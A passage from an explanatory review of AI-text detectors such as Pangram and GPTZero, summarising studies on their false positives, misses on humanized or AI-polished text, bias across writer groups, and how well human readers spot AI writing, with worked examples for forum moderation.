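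The essays in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* are closer to what ordinary people write. Applicants to a master's program in public policy each wrote at least five essays of roughly 250 to 500 words. Three of the six application rounds closed before ChatGPT could have had much influence. GPTZero and Pangram return "AI", "mixed" or "human", and GPTZero adds a confidence level, so an institution has to decide which verdicts count as AI use. The table shows how often each choice would have led to a wrong flag in those three rounds.

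| Verdicts counted as AI use | Essays wrongly flagged | Applicants with at least one wrong flag |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero: "AI", high confidence | 0.1–0.3% | 0.5–1.4% |
| GPTZero: "AI" or "mixed", high confidence | 0.6–1.0% | 2.9–4.3% |
| GPTZero: "AI" or "mixed", any confidence | 1.0–1.6% | 4.7–6.8% |
| Pangram: "AI" | 0.0–0.1% | 0.2–0.5% |
| Pangram: "AI" or "mixed" | 1.4–2.8% | 6.3–11.9% |

The highest figure, 11.9 percent, comes from the 2022 round, whose deadline was one day after ChatGPT's release. A few of those flags could be correct, though the researchers assume none are. Even in the earlier rounds, counting "mixed" verdicts raised the share of applicants Pangram wrongly flagged from under half a percent to 6 or 7 percent.

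A program that forbids all use of AI, as this one did, has good reason to count "mixed" verdicts, because a partly AI-written essay also breaks the rule. But "mixed" verdicts are much weaker evidence than "AI" verdicts. In 2025 Pangram labelled 23.2 percent of essays "AI" and 11.3 percent "mixed". If it still made mistakes as often as it did before ChatGPT, under 1 percent of the "AI" verdicts were wrong, but up to 12 to 24 percent of the "mixed" ones could have been.

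The same researchers found that stray text in a file can also change the verdict. Before the main analysis, they removed formatting marks, page headers, applicants' details and copies of the essay questions. This changed the verdict on 1,015 essays (2.7 percent), 865 of them from AI to not AI. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* notes that Pangram 4.1's documentation warns about errors from extracting text from PDF files and lists reference lists as out of scope. A moderator who pastes in a whole page, with its menus and quoted replies, shouldn't expect the error rates that researchers get from clean text.

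### AI writing, plain and disguised

Epoch AI also measured how much AI text the three detectors missed. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 297 passages imitating particular authors from the human sample, then 297 on matching topics from short, ordinary requests, such as one for a story about a lost dog. Pangram missed none of the passages from ordinary requests, Originality.ai missed one and GPTZero missed two, but the detectors missed many more of the imitations.

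| Detector | All imitations missed | Blog posts missed | Fiction missed | Scientific writing missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 10% | 4% | 1% | 25% |
| GPTZero | 11% | 6% | 2% | 24% |
| Originality.ai | 18% | 19% | 5% | 29% |

Epoch AI counted "mixed" verdicts on these passages as misses. If it had counted them as catches, Pangram would have missed 6 percent and GPTZero 9 percent. The admissions office faced the same choice, but here counting "mixed" verdicts as AI has the opposite effect, because it catches more AI text.

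All three detectors did worst on scientific writing. This is probably because scientific prose is formulaic whoever writes it, so human and AI versions are more alike, but Epoch AI did not test this. Results also depended on which AI wrote the text. Of 33 scientific passages from each model, Pangram missed 16 by Gemini, but only four by Claude and five by GPT-5.5. The samples are small, so these rates are rough, but they suggest that a single miss rate for "AI text" in general would be misleading.

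Detectors may miss more AI text outside the laboratory, even when nobody has tried to disguise it. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human and 200 AI texts from standard categories such as news and Reddit posts, and neither detector made a mistake. But on 105 recent articles from seven websites that journalists had identified as publishing AI text, Pangram classed 31 percent as human and GPTZero 30 percent.

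The researchers assume that all 105 articles were AI-written, but they could not check this. If those sites also publish some human work, some of the apparent misses are correct verdicts. Still, the detectors disagreed on 19 articles, so at least one detector was wrong about each of those. The detectors' confidence scores did not help find the errors. Pangram's average confidence was the maximum possible for the 30 articles it at first labelled human.

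Humanizers can produce much higher miss rates. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, researchers at the University of Notre Dame ran AI-rewritten research abstracts through one commercial humanizer, and over 96 percent of the results passed as human on both Pangram and GPTZero. Jabarian and Imas tested a different humanizer on an earlier version of Pangram, and Pangram missed at most 5 percent in any category. Neither number is a general evasion rate because each depends on the specific humanizer and detector version. A host can't know which combination it faces, so it should assume that anyone willing to pay for a humanizer has a fair chance of evading detection.

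The Notre Dame team did not check whether the rewritten abstracts still described the research correctly, so the test provides no evidence on whether humanizers garble technical content. If they do, a reviewer who reads for accuracy could catch what the detector missed, which would be an advantage for a conduct rule.

### Human writing that an AI has polished

The most troubling results in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* concern people who wrote their own text and asked an AI to improve it. The researchers collected 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, 306 from 2013 to 2015 and 336 from 2023 to 2025. They had Gemini 3 Flash, a small Google model, produce three new versions of each abstract. It refined the abstract once without seeing the article and once with access to it, then wrote a new abstract from the article alone.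 Pangram and GPTZero then scored everything, and the researchers counted a score of 0.5 or more as a flag.

Pangram caught over 97 percent of the wholly new abstracts and GPTZero about 85 percent, which agrees with the other tests. The high flag rates mentioned earlier are for abstracts that the AI refined without seeing the article. Pangram flagged 64 percent of the older abstracts in this group and GPTZero 38 percent, though neither had flagged the originals. For the newer abstracts, the rates were 80 and 49 percent.

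A different threshold would not have helped much. On the newer abstracts, raising Pangram's threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 reduced the share of refined versions it flagged from 85 to 80 percent.

The test doesn't show what happens when an AI only fixes grammar. The researchers note that they told the AI to improve the prose and make at least some changes, and did not limit it to corrections. A model told to improve a paragraph will often replace most of its sentences. But Rajendhran and colleagues found that Pangram 4 flagged 55 percent of human essays after minor corrections alone, so lighter editing reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

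The results also varied by discipline. The table covers the abstracts from 2023 to 2025.

| Discipline | Published version flagged by Pangram | Published version flagged by GPTZero | Refined version flagged by Pangram | Refined version flagged by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 2% | 1% | 74% | 46% |
| Computer science | 10% | 6% | 70% | 36% |
| Political science | 24% | 15% | 86% | 54% |
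| Theology | 27% | 15% | 92% | 58% |

Nobody knows how many of these authors used AI, so flags on the published versions are not necessarily mistakes, and the first two columns are not enough to show that detectors are biased against theologians. A simple bias is unlikely because Pangram flagged none of the 152 political science and theology abstracts from 2013 to 2015, which implies a true error rate of at most about 2 percent for writing of that period. Either scholars in those fields now use AI more than chemists do, or their writing has changed since then.

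Abstracts with more long words and more academic vocabulary tended to get higher scores. The researchers calculated these correlations on originals and AI rewrites together, and the AI rewriting could have added the long words. The correlations therefore don't show that a person who uses many long words is more likely to be flagged, or that vocabulary explains the difference between fields.

Whether flagging AI-polished text is an error depends on the rule. Desai and colleagues included 8,539 documents in which a person supplied the ideas and an AI wrote or edited the prose. The best general-purpose models labelled 81 to 83 percent of these as AI prose, which the researchers scored as correct. The Notre Dame team describe the same kind of verdict as a risk of false accusation. Both views are reasonable, because Desai and colleagues were asking who produced the wording, while the Notre Dame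 team were asking who might be punished.

A forum that bans any AI wording can agree with Desai and colleagues, but many rules, like English Wikipedia's, allow some AI copyediting. A Wikipedia editor who asks a chatbot to tidy a paragraph may follow the rule and still produce text that Pangram flags more than half the time.

### General-purpose models as detectors

Desai and colleagues also tested whether a host needs a specialised detector. They took 36,427 documents from 24 public collections and ran ten general-purpose models on each document. They then compared 72 models, released from July 2024 to November 2026, on a sample of 860 documents. The models had no web access and no examples of anyone's writing.

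Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one of the 9,687 English human documents, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each flagged about 0.1 percent. All three caught at least 97 percent of wholly AI-written documents, as did Pangram 4.1 after rounding. In the smaller sample, accuracy at judging who wrote the prose rose from 55 percent for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to 75 percent for GPT-5.2 in 2025 and 94 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026.

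Checking 1,000 documents cost $27 with GPT-6.1 Sol and $376 with Pangram at standard prices, so almost any forum, or any member who suspects another, could afford to do it. But error rates vary greatly between models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a cheap model whose weights anyone can download, wrongly flagged over 2 percent of the human documents, roughly 200 times Gemini 4 Carbon's rate. A member who pastes a stranger's post into the nearest available chatbot may therefore get a confident verdict of very little value.

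The researchers found little sign that the models had seen these documents during training, although the collections are public. Two of the models were tested on 200 stories that people or AI models had written after those two models' training ended, and they judged the prose almost as accurately as they did on the older fiction. The leading models also do not seem to have relied on dates, for example by reasoning that a text mentioning 2015 must be human. When the researchers changed every year in 190 documents to 2026, these models changed no more verdicts than they did when asked twice about the same text.

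The results on recent journalism are harder to interpret because the researchers had no independent knowledge of who wrote the articles. They collected 1,000 American news articles and opinion pieces from 10 and 11 November 2026 and used Pangram's verdicts as the standard. Of the 812 articles that Pangram classified as human, Gemini 4 Carbon flagged 0.5 percent and other leading models flagged up to 5 percent. Some of these may be AI-written articles that Pangram missed. Of the 188 that Pangram classified as AI-written, Gemini 4 Carbon classified about 22 percent, or roughly 40 articles, as human. Both detectors had false positive rates near zero on older human text, but nobody knows which was right about these articles, so it is still an assumption that those rates hold for recent news.

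Bradley Emi, a co-author of the study, works for Pangram Labs, which also donated credits for the research. The main finding doesn't favour the company, since it suggests that cheaper general-purpose models can do the same job. The connection matters more for the news articles, where the study treats Pangram's verdicts as correct, and for AI-edited text, on which it doesn't score Pangram. In other studies, GPTZero gave the admissions researchers free access to its software, and the Notre Dame team thank Pangram for the use of its detector.

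The same models can often identify human authors too. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named the writer of 55 percent of 15,136 anonymous peer reviews for a 2020 machine-learning conference. Those reviews and their authors' names had never been public, so the model could not have memorised the answers. It also named the account behind 31 percent of recent Reddit comments. That figure was 69 percent for people with over 500 posts in the same community in the past year and 2 percent for people with none. When the model rated its confidence at 25 percent or higher, it was right 87 percent of the time.

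Apart from the risk of a false accusation, a moderator who asks a general-purpose model whether an AI wrote a post risks exposing the writer, because the model may be able to name the person behind a pseudonym. The forum's most active members are the most exposed, and they also run the highest risk of a false flag. This may not matter much on a home computing forum, but it could put someone in danger on a forum for whistleblowers or people leaving abusive partners.

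An identity rule also conflicts with one way of protecting a pseudonym, which is having an AI reword your posts to hide your style. When Desai and colleagues did this with Reddit comments, Claude Opus 5.5 named 10 percent of the commenters, compared with 17 percent without the rewording. People who do this for their own safety get partial protection, but their posts are then in AI wording, which detectors are designed to flag.

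### Short posts, other languages and newer prose

The answer about the wireless connection, at perhaps 60 words, would be too short for almost all of these tests. Epoch AI used passages of about 500 words, the documents in the study by Desai and colleagues averaged 751, and Visokay and colleagues left out web pages with under 500 characters of main text. Jabarian and Imas tested reviews of under 50 words, where Pangram's false positive rate was around 2 percent. That is a better guess than 0.01 percent for the replies and comments that make up most of a forum's traffic, though it comes from a few hundred reviews and a detector that is now a year old.

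Detectors also miss more AI text in languages other than English. Visokay and colleagues found that Pangram 4 caught only about 71 percent of non-English AI text. Binoculars, the detector based on perplexity, caught 15 percent, so the researchers used it only on English pages. There is much less evidence on how often detectors wrongly flag people writing in other languages, because researchers struggle to find human text they are sure contains no machine translation. Desai and colleagues excluded all non-English documents from their false-positive count for that reason.

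Results on old writing may also not apply to people writing now. Nearly all the low false positive rates come from tests on text that predates ChatGPT, which researchers use because its age proves that a person wrote it. People have since read a great deal of AI prose, and some may have picked up its habits. If so, their unaided writing would look more like an AI's than the human writing in those tests does. Researchers can't settle this with recent text from the web, because they can't be sure whether a person or an AI wrote it.

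A small part of the corpus used by Desai and colleagues avoids this problem. People wrote these 50 recent stories in their own words from AI outlines. Pangram 4.1 labelled the prose of two stories as AI-written, compared with none of the 9,687 other human documents. Two stories are weak evidence, and the AI outlines may have influenced the wording, but the result is a reason not to assume that the false-positive rate for current human writing is zero.

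Even a well-measured error rate can go out of date quickly, because companies keep changing their detectors. In four studies from 2026, the admissions researchers used Pangram 3.1, the Notre Dame team used 3.2, Epoch AI used 3.3.2, and Desai and colleagues used 4.1. Some of the differences between their results may come from the differences between these versions. Epoch AI warns that companies can update detectors without notice, so a host that relies on a published error rate may be running software that no researcher has tested. The host should at least record the version behind each flag, because a writer who appeals three months later may be unable to reproduce the result.

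### The error that matters most for an identity rule

Suppose the computing forum bans AI authors but lets members use AI to polish their own answers. It receives 1,000 posts a week. AI wrote 50 of them, people wrote 100 and polished them with AI, and people wrote the other 850 unaided. If the detector performs as Pangram did in these tests, and results on long text carry over to forum posts, it will flag about 48 of the 50 AI posts, 64 of the 100 polished posts, and probably none of the 850 unaided ones. More than half of the flagged posts will therefore have followed the rules.

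The exact numbers depend on how heavily members edit. If the detector flagged 38 percent of polished posts, GPTZero's lower rate, and caught the same share of AI posts as before, polished posts would still make up about 44 percent of the flags. A forum whose members only correct their spelling would see fewer wrong flags. Even a detector that never flagged unaided human writing would barely improve these figures, because almost none of the wrong flags fall on such writing.

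The forum could make all 64 flags correct by banning AI polishing too. But it would then punish people for using a writing aid on answers they had worked out themselves, and it would still miss the members who try hardest to cheat. If half of the 50 AI posts went through a humanizer as effective as the one in the Notre Dame test, the detector would catch about 25 of the 50 and still flag the same 64 polished posts.

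For long English text, the error that matters most is now treating AI-edited writing as AI-written, not the error that made OpenAI withdraw its detector. Better detectors of wording won't fix this, because the AI did supply some of the words. To enforce a rule that allows AI editing, a moderator has to find out how the person used the AI, which requires drafts, a chat log or an honest answer from the writer.

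## Whose writing detectors wrongly flag

A detector with a low average error rate can still make most of its mistakes on one group of writers. In the best-known example, Stanford University researchers found in 2023 that popular detectors flagged most of a set of English essays by non-native speakers but hardly any by American schoolchildren. Researchers have since examined whether the same thing happens with newer detectors, other languages and other groups.

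### The 2023 study of exam essays

Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, ran seven detectors on 91 essays written for the TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by US eighth-graders. The TOEFL essays came from a Chinese educational forum. On average, the detectors flagged 61 percent of the TOEFL essays and 5 percent of the American ones. All seven flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays, and only two of the 91 escaped every detector.

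The researchers suspected that low perplexity was the cause. People with a limited vocabulary tend to choose common words, which a language model predicts easily. The 18 essays that every detector flagged had lower perplexity than the rest. To test this, the researchers asked ChatGPT to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's, and the average share flagged fell from 61 to 12 percent. They then had ChatGPT simplify the American essays as if a non-native speaker had written them, and the share flagged rose from 5 to 57 percent.

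The first half of this experiment is stronger evidence than the second. ChatGPT's edits put AI wording into the TOEFL essays, so detectors that recognised AI wording should have flagged more of them, yet they flagged far fewer. The increase for the American essays could have come from the simpler vocabulary or from an AI having written some of the words. In *How accurate is Pangram AI Detection on ESL?*, an article on the website of the detector company Pangram, Emi (2025) makes the related criticism that the team still counted the AI-modified essays as human.

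The two groups of writers also differed in more than their first language. An exam candidate writing a formal argument and a 13-year-old writing for school would probably produce different prose even if both were native speakers. Kirichenko (2026), in *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, tested the effect of writing conditions by giving AI models the same 45 Russian writing tasks under different instructions. Changing the instructions lowered the scores from three of the four scoring methods and raised those from the fourth, although the same models had written the texts. The experiment used only AI text, so it doesn't show how exam conditions affect people, but it is a reason not to attribute the whole gap between 61 and 5 percent to language background.

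Liang and colleagues also point out that their samples were small and that most of the detectors were built on GPT-2, a 2019 language model.

### Later detectors on the same essays

Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, ran a newer commercial detector, Plagramme, on both sets of essays. The companies behind Pangram and GPTZero have published their own results on the TOEFL essays.

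| Detector | TOEFL essays flagged | US essays flagged | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of seven detectors, 2023 | 61% | 5% | Liang and colleagues |
| Plagramme | 23% | 0% | Al Ali and colleagues |
| GPTZero | 1.1% | not given | GPTZero's own figure, quoted by Emi |
| Pangram | 0% | not given | Pangram's own figure, from Emi |

GPTZero also classed 6.6 percent of the TOEFL essays as "Possible AI content", so its false-positive rate depends on whether a host acts on that verdict. Plagramme scores individual sentences, so the researchers averaged those scores to get a verdict for each essay. Plagramme's 23 percent is well below the average for 2023, but the gap between the two groups is still large.

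A detector that flags 0 of 91 essays could still have a true error rate of up to about 3 percent. The essays have also been public since 2023, so a company could train its detector on them, although Emi reports that Pangram did not. In Pangram's larger test of 25,021 texts by English learners, including the 91, the detector flagged 0.032 percent, or about eight, compared with a general false positive rate of 0.01 percent. Emi also quotes figures from Turnitin, which sells plagiarism and AI detection to universities. On texts of at least 300 words, its detector wrongly flagged 1.4 percent of those by non-native writers and 1.3 percent of those by native writers. Both companies were reporting on their own products.

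The best independent evidence comes from *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, a university study that found no sign of a higher false positive rate for international applicants or for applicants who had submitted TOEFL or IELTS scores. The essays were written for real admissions decisions, and a gap close to the size of the one in 2023 would have been obvious, though a smaller one might have been missed. GPTZero's strictest setting probably flagged only 20 to 50 applicants wrongly across the three application rounds before ChatGPT, too few to rule out a moderately higher rate for one group. The applicants also wrote English well enough to apply to an American master's program, so the result may not hold for beginners.

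### The same manuscript before and after editing

Park and colleagues compared each non-native author's manuscript with its professionally edited version. The 135,389 pairs came from Wordvice, a company whose human editors correct academic English. One of the researchers works there. Both versions had the same author, topic and argument, so any consistent difference in their detector scores had to come from the wording.

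The researchers tested 13 detectors that anyone can download. They calculated false positive rates on the 104,752 pairs from 2018 to 2022, when AI could have written very little of the text. The table shows eight of the detectors.

| Detector | Originals flagged | Edited versions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | 100% | 100% |
| RoBERTa | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
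| LastDE+ | 19.9% | 27.3% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| BiScope | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The range from 0 to 100 percent is partly due to the researchers converting each detector's output to a scale from 0 to 1 and counting anything above 0.5 as a flag. A policy cap would have given Log-rank a much lower false positive rate, but Log-rank might then have caught little AI text.

The same human corrections made MAGE less likely to flag a document and Fast-DetectGPT more likely to. Fast-DetectGPT scored about 6,700 more documents above the threshold after editing than before. Heavier editing tended to change scores more. MAGE's average score fell by 0.03 for the least edited fifth of documents and by 0.21 for the most edited fifth. But the amount of editing explained at most 4 percent of the variation in score changes for any detector, so it is a poor predictor of how a particular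 manuscript's score will change.

Editing by a native speaker raised the scores from some detectors and lowered them from others, which suggests that not all detectors penalise non-native English. The study can't show whether non-native authors are wrongly flagged more often than native ones, because it included no native authors. It also included no commercial detectors, so the results don't show whether human editing affects a verdict from Pangram or GPTZero.

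### Czech essays and the limits of perplexity

Al Ali and colleagues tested whether the perplexity explanation also holds in Czech. They compared 450 essays by non-native speakers who had studied Czech for at least two years with 450 essays by native schoolchildren. The non-native essays were less predictable, with an average perplexity of about 32, compared with 24 for the native ones (converted from the study's entropy scores). On the English essays from 2023, the same method gave about 12 for the TOEFL essays and 20 for the American ones, which confirms the original pattern.

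The researchers attribute the difference to two features of learners' writing that have opposite effects. A small vocabulary makes a text more predictable, while spelling and grammar mistakes make it less so. Czech words have many different endings, which gives learners more chances to make mistakes, and in these essays the mistakes had more effect than the simple vocabulary. "Non-native" is therefore too broad a category to predict how a detector will classify a text. Careful writing by an advanced learner could be more predictable than a native speaker's, while the writing of a beginner who makes a mistake in every line could be less predictable.

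Three types of detector showed no consistent bias against the non-native writers. Plagramme flagged 2 of their 100 essays and 1 of the schoolchildren's 100, a difference that could be chance. A simple word-frequency detector flagged 9 percent and 6 percent, which could also be chance.

The third detector, which the researchers trained themselves, was bad at judging both native and non-native essays. In the first test, it flagged 48 percent of the non-native essays and 28 percent of the native ones. But only the native essays contained non-breaking spaces, an invisible formatting character that made the detector treat them as human. When the researchers replaced these with ordinary spaces, the detector flagged 58 percent of the native essays. An audit that stopped at the first result would have wrongly reported a large bias against non-native speakers.

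Perplexity doesn't explain Plagramme's results in English either. The detector flagged 23 percent of the TOEFL essays and none of the American ones, but its scores barely correlated with how predictable each essay was. Something else about the TOEFL essays must have triggered it, and the researchers don't know what.

### Autistic writers, dialects and other groups

Some autistic people say that others often mistake their writing for an AI's. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, tested whether an AI detector makes the same mistake. They collected about 60,000 Reddit posts, some from 13 communities for autistic people and the rest from 12 general communities with similarly long personal posts. The detector flagged 1.9 percent of posts from the autism communities and 1.5 percent of the others. It was more likely to be wrong about shorter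 posts, and the autism posts were shorter on average, so the researchers repeated the test with every post cut to 300 words. The detector then flagged 1.7 percent of the autism posts and 1.2 percent of the others.

The difference is statistically reliable but small, about five extra flags per thousand posts. It is also hard to attribute to autism, because the researchers knew where each person had posted but not whether they were autistic. Random errors in sorting people would normally make a real difference look smaller, but the communities also discuss different subjects, which could itself create a difference. Low perplexity doesn't explain the result, because perplexity was slightly higher in the autism posts.

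The detector is another reason for caution, because it was a 2019 OpenAI model designed to recognise text from GPT-2. A version of the same detector, RoBERTa, flagged 93 percent of the manuscripts in the study by Park and colleagues. The two teams may have set it up differently, but the jump from under 2 percent on Reddit to 93 percent on academic prose suggests that the kind of text affects this detector's results far more than whether the writer is autistic does.

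*BAID* (Basu, Zhang and Raheja, 2025) covers more groups. The researchers work for Superhuman, the company behind the writing assistant Grammarly. They collected over 200,000 human texts in seven categories, including demographics, age, dialect and political leaning, and had AI models rewrite each one. They then ran four free detectors at their default settings. The paper describes the main disparity as low recall. The researchers calculated recall on the human texts, as the share that a detector correctly classed as human, so low recall here means false accusations rather than missed AI text, its usual meaning. The table converts some of the results into false positive rates.

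| Human-written texts | Desklib | E5-small | Radar | ZipPy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays by English learners | 23% | 80% | 37% | 83% |
| Essays by other students | 15% | 76% | 35% | 77% |
| Essays by students with a disability | 19% | 81% | 35% | 74% |
| Essays by students without one | 16% | 63% | 34% | 85% |
| Blog posts by teenagers | 8% | 45% | 69% | 5% |
| Blog posts by people in their forties | 20% | 72% | 74% | 4% |
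| Short texts in African American English | 80% | 29% | 48% | 2% |
| Short texts in standard American English | 65% | 3% | 28% | 1% |

All four detectors flagged writing by English learners more often than writing by other students, and African American English more often than standard American English. The gaps for learners were 2 to 8 percentage points, much smaller than the differences between detectors. The dialect gaps were larger, except with ZipPy, but the texts were short and came from different collections, so dialect may not be the only cause. One detector flagged writing by students with disabilities much more often than writing by other students, while another flagged it less often.

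At their default settings, these detectors were too inaccurate to use on anyone. Desklib, the best of them on student essays, caught about 99 percent of the AI versions. But if 5 percent of submitted essays were AI-written, only 18 percent of its flags on English learners and 26 percent of its flags on other students would be right. Even in a fairer version with the same average error rate, about three-quarters of the flags would be wrong.

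### What each kind of error does to a group

A high false positive rate harms a group's honest members, who lose posts or have to defend themselves. It also makes the whole group look guilty, because a moderator who counts flags without knowing about the bias will conclude that English learners use AI more than other people. The moderator may then give more weight to the next flag on a learner's post, even though that flag is less reliable.

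A detector that catches less AI writing in one dialect can harm honest people who write in that dialect, even though no one is accused when it misses AI text. Dishonest writers in the dialect gain an advantage over everyone they compete with, including the honest ones. Flags on the dialect also become less reliable, even if the false positive rate stays the same. If the detector in the first worked example caught 50 percent of AI text instead of 90 percent, the share of its flags that were right would fall from 83 to 72 percent.

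A group can also receive more wrong flags from an unbiased detector if its writing is scanned more often. Emi warns that teachers who are more suspicious of non-native speakers may run more of those students' essays through a detector. If a moderator scans one group's posts twice as often, that group will get twice as many wrong flags per post written. A forum can prevent this by scanning every post or a random sample.

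### Do detectors measure how typical a text is?

Smirnov (2026) argues in *Amplifying, Not Learning* that many of these errors have a single cause. Most trained detectors start from an existing language model, which already represents how typical, or predictable, a piece of text is. According to Smirnov, training mainly strengthens this signal, so the detector partly measures typicality instead of authorship. Careful, formal human prose is usually typical, as AI prose is, so a detector can mistake it for AI writing.

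A simple formula shows where the mistake comes from. The strength of the evidence that an AI wrote a text *x* is the ratio

*P*<sub>A</sub>(*x*) / *P*<sub>H</sub>(*x*),

the text's probability from an AI source divided by its probability from a human one. A conventional sentence in a scientific abstract scores high on both, so it is weak evidence either way. A detector that looks only at how predictable the sentence is has something like the top half of the ratio and ignores the bottom half. It therefore treats the sentence as strong evidence of AI. When Smirnov gradually restored the missing half to a perplexity-based score, the tendency to rank formal human writing as more machine-like than informal writing disappeared. Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, which already make a correction of this kind, did not have that tendency.

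Experiments on trained detectors support this explanation. When Smirnov turned up the setting that makes an AI's word choices less predictable, 86 of 100 AI texts that a detector had caught passed as human. Correcting the grammar in essays by non-native speakers raised their AI scores by 0.15 to 0.21, about three times the increase for fluent native writing. Editing *New York Times* articles, which were already clean, made almost no difference to their scores.

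Smirnov's results suggest that the people most at risk are fluent native speakers who write formally. When set to catch 90 percent of AI text, one detector wrongly flagged 8 percent of formal student essays by native speakers and 7 percent of scientific papers. It flagged only about 0.1 percent of non-native exam essays, African American speech transcripts and texts mixing Hindi with English. At its default threshold, the detector flagged 47 percent of the mixed Hindi and English texts, so a default threshold can create what looks like a bias against a dialect.

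Typicality could explain both this and the 2023 result, though the two appear to contradict each other. Exam English, with its stock phrases and common words, may well be more typical than an eighth-grader's prose. The Czech results fit too, since mistakes make a text less typical. The BAID results fit less well. Three of the four detectors flagged bloggers in their forties more often than teenagers, who probably write less formally. But Desklib and E5-small also flagged sentences in Gen Z slang more often than the same sentences in standard English, which is the opposite of what typicality predicts. Smirnov found that extremely unusual text can also trigger a flag, and that may be what happened here, though the sentences were also very short.

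Smirnov further argues that a detector must accept this bias to catch text from AI models it has never seen, because typicality is the main signal that carries over to new models. In one test, a detector had to flag 69 percent of formal human essays to catch 90 percent of text from unfamiliar models. In a comparison of 56 public detectors, those fairer to formal writers tended to be worse at catching text from unfamiliar models. However, the comparison left out 20 detectors that were poor at both, which would make any trade-off look stronger.

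The best commercial detectors don't show this trade-off on long English text. In the Notre Dame and Epoch AI tests, Pangram spared formal human prose and still caught nearly all undisguised AI text. In another comparison, by Visokay and colleagues, Pangram 4 flagged only two of the 20,100 older web pages, while an open model from the same company flagged 1,593, or 8 percent. Pangram 4 correctly classified all 1,593 of those pages as human.

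Smirnov does not name Pangram or GPTZero among the detectors tested, but the only remedy that worked in the paper may explain their success. That remedy was to train a detector on examples of formal human writing, though training on one group's writing could raise the error rate for another. Pangram does something similar on a large scale. According to Emi, the company repeatedly searches for the human texts that look most like AI and adds them to the training data, along with writing by non-native speakers. If that is why Pangram does well, typicality is a real weakness that developers can overcome with enough of the right examples. People whose way of writing is missing from the training data would still be at risk of being wrongly flagged.

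### Which findings apply to detectors in use now

The large gap between native and non-native writers found in 2023 comes from obsolete detectors, so 61 percent should not be quoted as the error rate of a current product. On long English text, GPTZero showed no detectable gap in the admissions study, and Pangram's own tests show almost none. The gap may persist in other products, since Plagramme still flagged nearly a quarter of the TOEFL essays.

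The studies by Park and colleagues and Basu and colleagues found high error rates in detectors that anyone can still download for free. A volunteer moderator with no budget could easily choose one and leave it at the default setting. That forum would then risk a false positive rate of 15 or 80 percent, and Pangram's good results would not apply to it.

The clearest remaining disadvantage for non-native speakers comes from rules about AI editing. In 2023, AI polishing helped the TOEFL essays pass as human, but now it makes writing more likely to be flagged. Shue, Jairath and Hu (2025), in *Response to “ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and artificial intelligence detection”*, describe a study of letters to a dermatology journal by authors from the United States and three Asian countries. After ChatGPT had improved the letters' readability, detectors flagged 75 to 85 percent of them, whatever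 the authors' language background. Du and Koga (2025), in *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection*, note that 97 to 100 percent of the originals had passed as human. They also object that working in the United States is a poor indicator of being a native speaker, which weakens the comparison between the two groups but not the finding about polishing.

A detector that treats all polished text the same can still flag one group more often if that group uses AI help more. Suppose that 40 percent of a forum's non-native speakers and 10 percent of its native speakers polish their own answers with AI, and that the detector flags 64 percent of polished answers and no others. It will flag 26 percent of the non-native speakers' answers and 6 percent of the native speakers', although everyone worked out their own answer. The admissions data suggest that such a difference in AI use is realistic.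 In 2025, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69 percent of international applicants and 39 percent of domestic ones. Its "AI" verdict includes human drafts that an AI has rewritten, so some of those applicants may have used AI mainly for help with their English.

Almost all the evidence on autistic writers, people with disabilities and speakers of nonstandard dialects comes from tests of old or free detectors. Good overall results for a commercial detector don't show how often it wrongly flags groups this small. None of these studies tested Pangram or GPTZero on short forum posts in African American English, or on posts by people known to be autistic.

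## Whom human readers suspect of using AI

Most accusations of AI writing begin with a reader's suspicion. On the computing forum, the regulars suspected the wireless answer before anyone ran it through a detector. Human readers, like detectors, have false positive and false negative rates, and researchers can measure them in the same way.

### How often readers are right

Most people do little better than guessing when they try to tell AI content from human content. Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies of this from 2025 and early 2026. Only two of the 24 accuracy estimates for text were clearly above 50 percent. On application statements and academic texts, average accuracy was 58 percent. The review may slightly understate people's ability, because Ramos calculated the uncertainty from the number of readers, regardless of how many texts each one judged. For example,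 two admissions raters in one study recognised AI-written statements with 97 and 99 percent accuracy, but this did not count as clearly better than chance because there were only two raters.

A larger experiment had a similar result. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), 1,054 people judged news texts, and their scores for human and AI texts were almost identical. Text from small, openly available models was as hard to recognise as text from GPT-4o.

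Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, measured how often readers miss AI writing and how often they accuse innocent writers, which an overall accuracy near 50 percent doesn't show. They used nonfiction articles of under 1,000 words, half from American publications and half written by an AI to the same titles. Four readers who did not use chatbots for writing flagged 57 percent of the AI articles and 52 percent of the human ones, yet rated their confidence at 4 out of 5 on average. If 5 percent of a forum's posts are AI-written, a flag from a reader like this raises the probability that a post is AI-written only to 5.5 percent. Combining such readers' judgments hardly helps, since a majority vote of five judging independently would flag 62 percent of AI articles and 53 percent of human ones.

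Five other readers, who often used chatbots for editing and similar work, did much better without any training. On the same articles, they flagged 93 percent of the AI texts and 3 to 4 percent of the human ones. If 5 percent of articles were AI-written, a little over half of their flags would be right. They also judged four more sets, some of which contained AI articles rewritten to avoid detection. By majority vote, they misjudged only one of 300 articles and flagged no human ones, but individual results varied.

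| Reader | AI articles caught | Human articles flagged | Human articles flagged in worst set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 97% | 7% | 23% |
| Expert 2 | 88% | 12% | 30% |
| Expert 3 | 59% | 2% | 7% |
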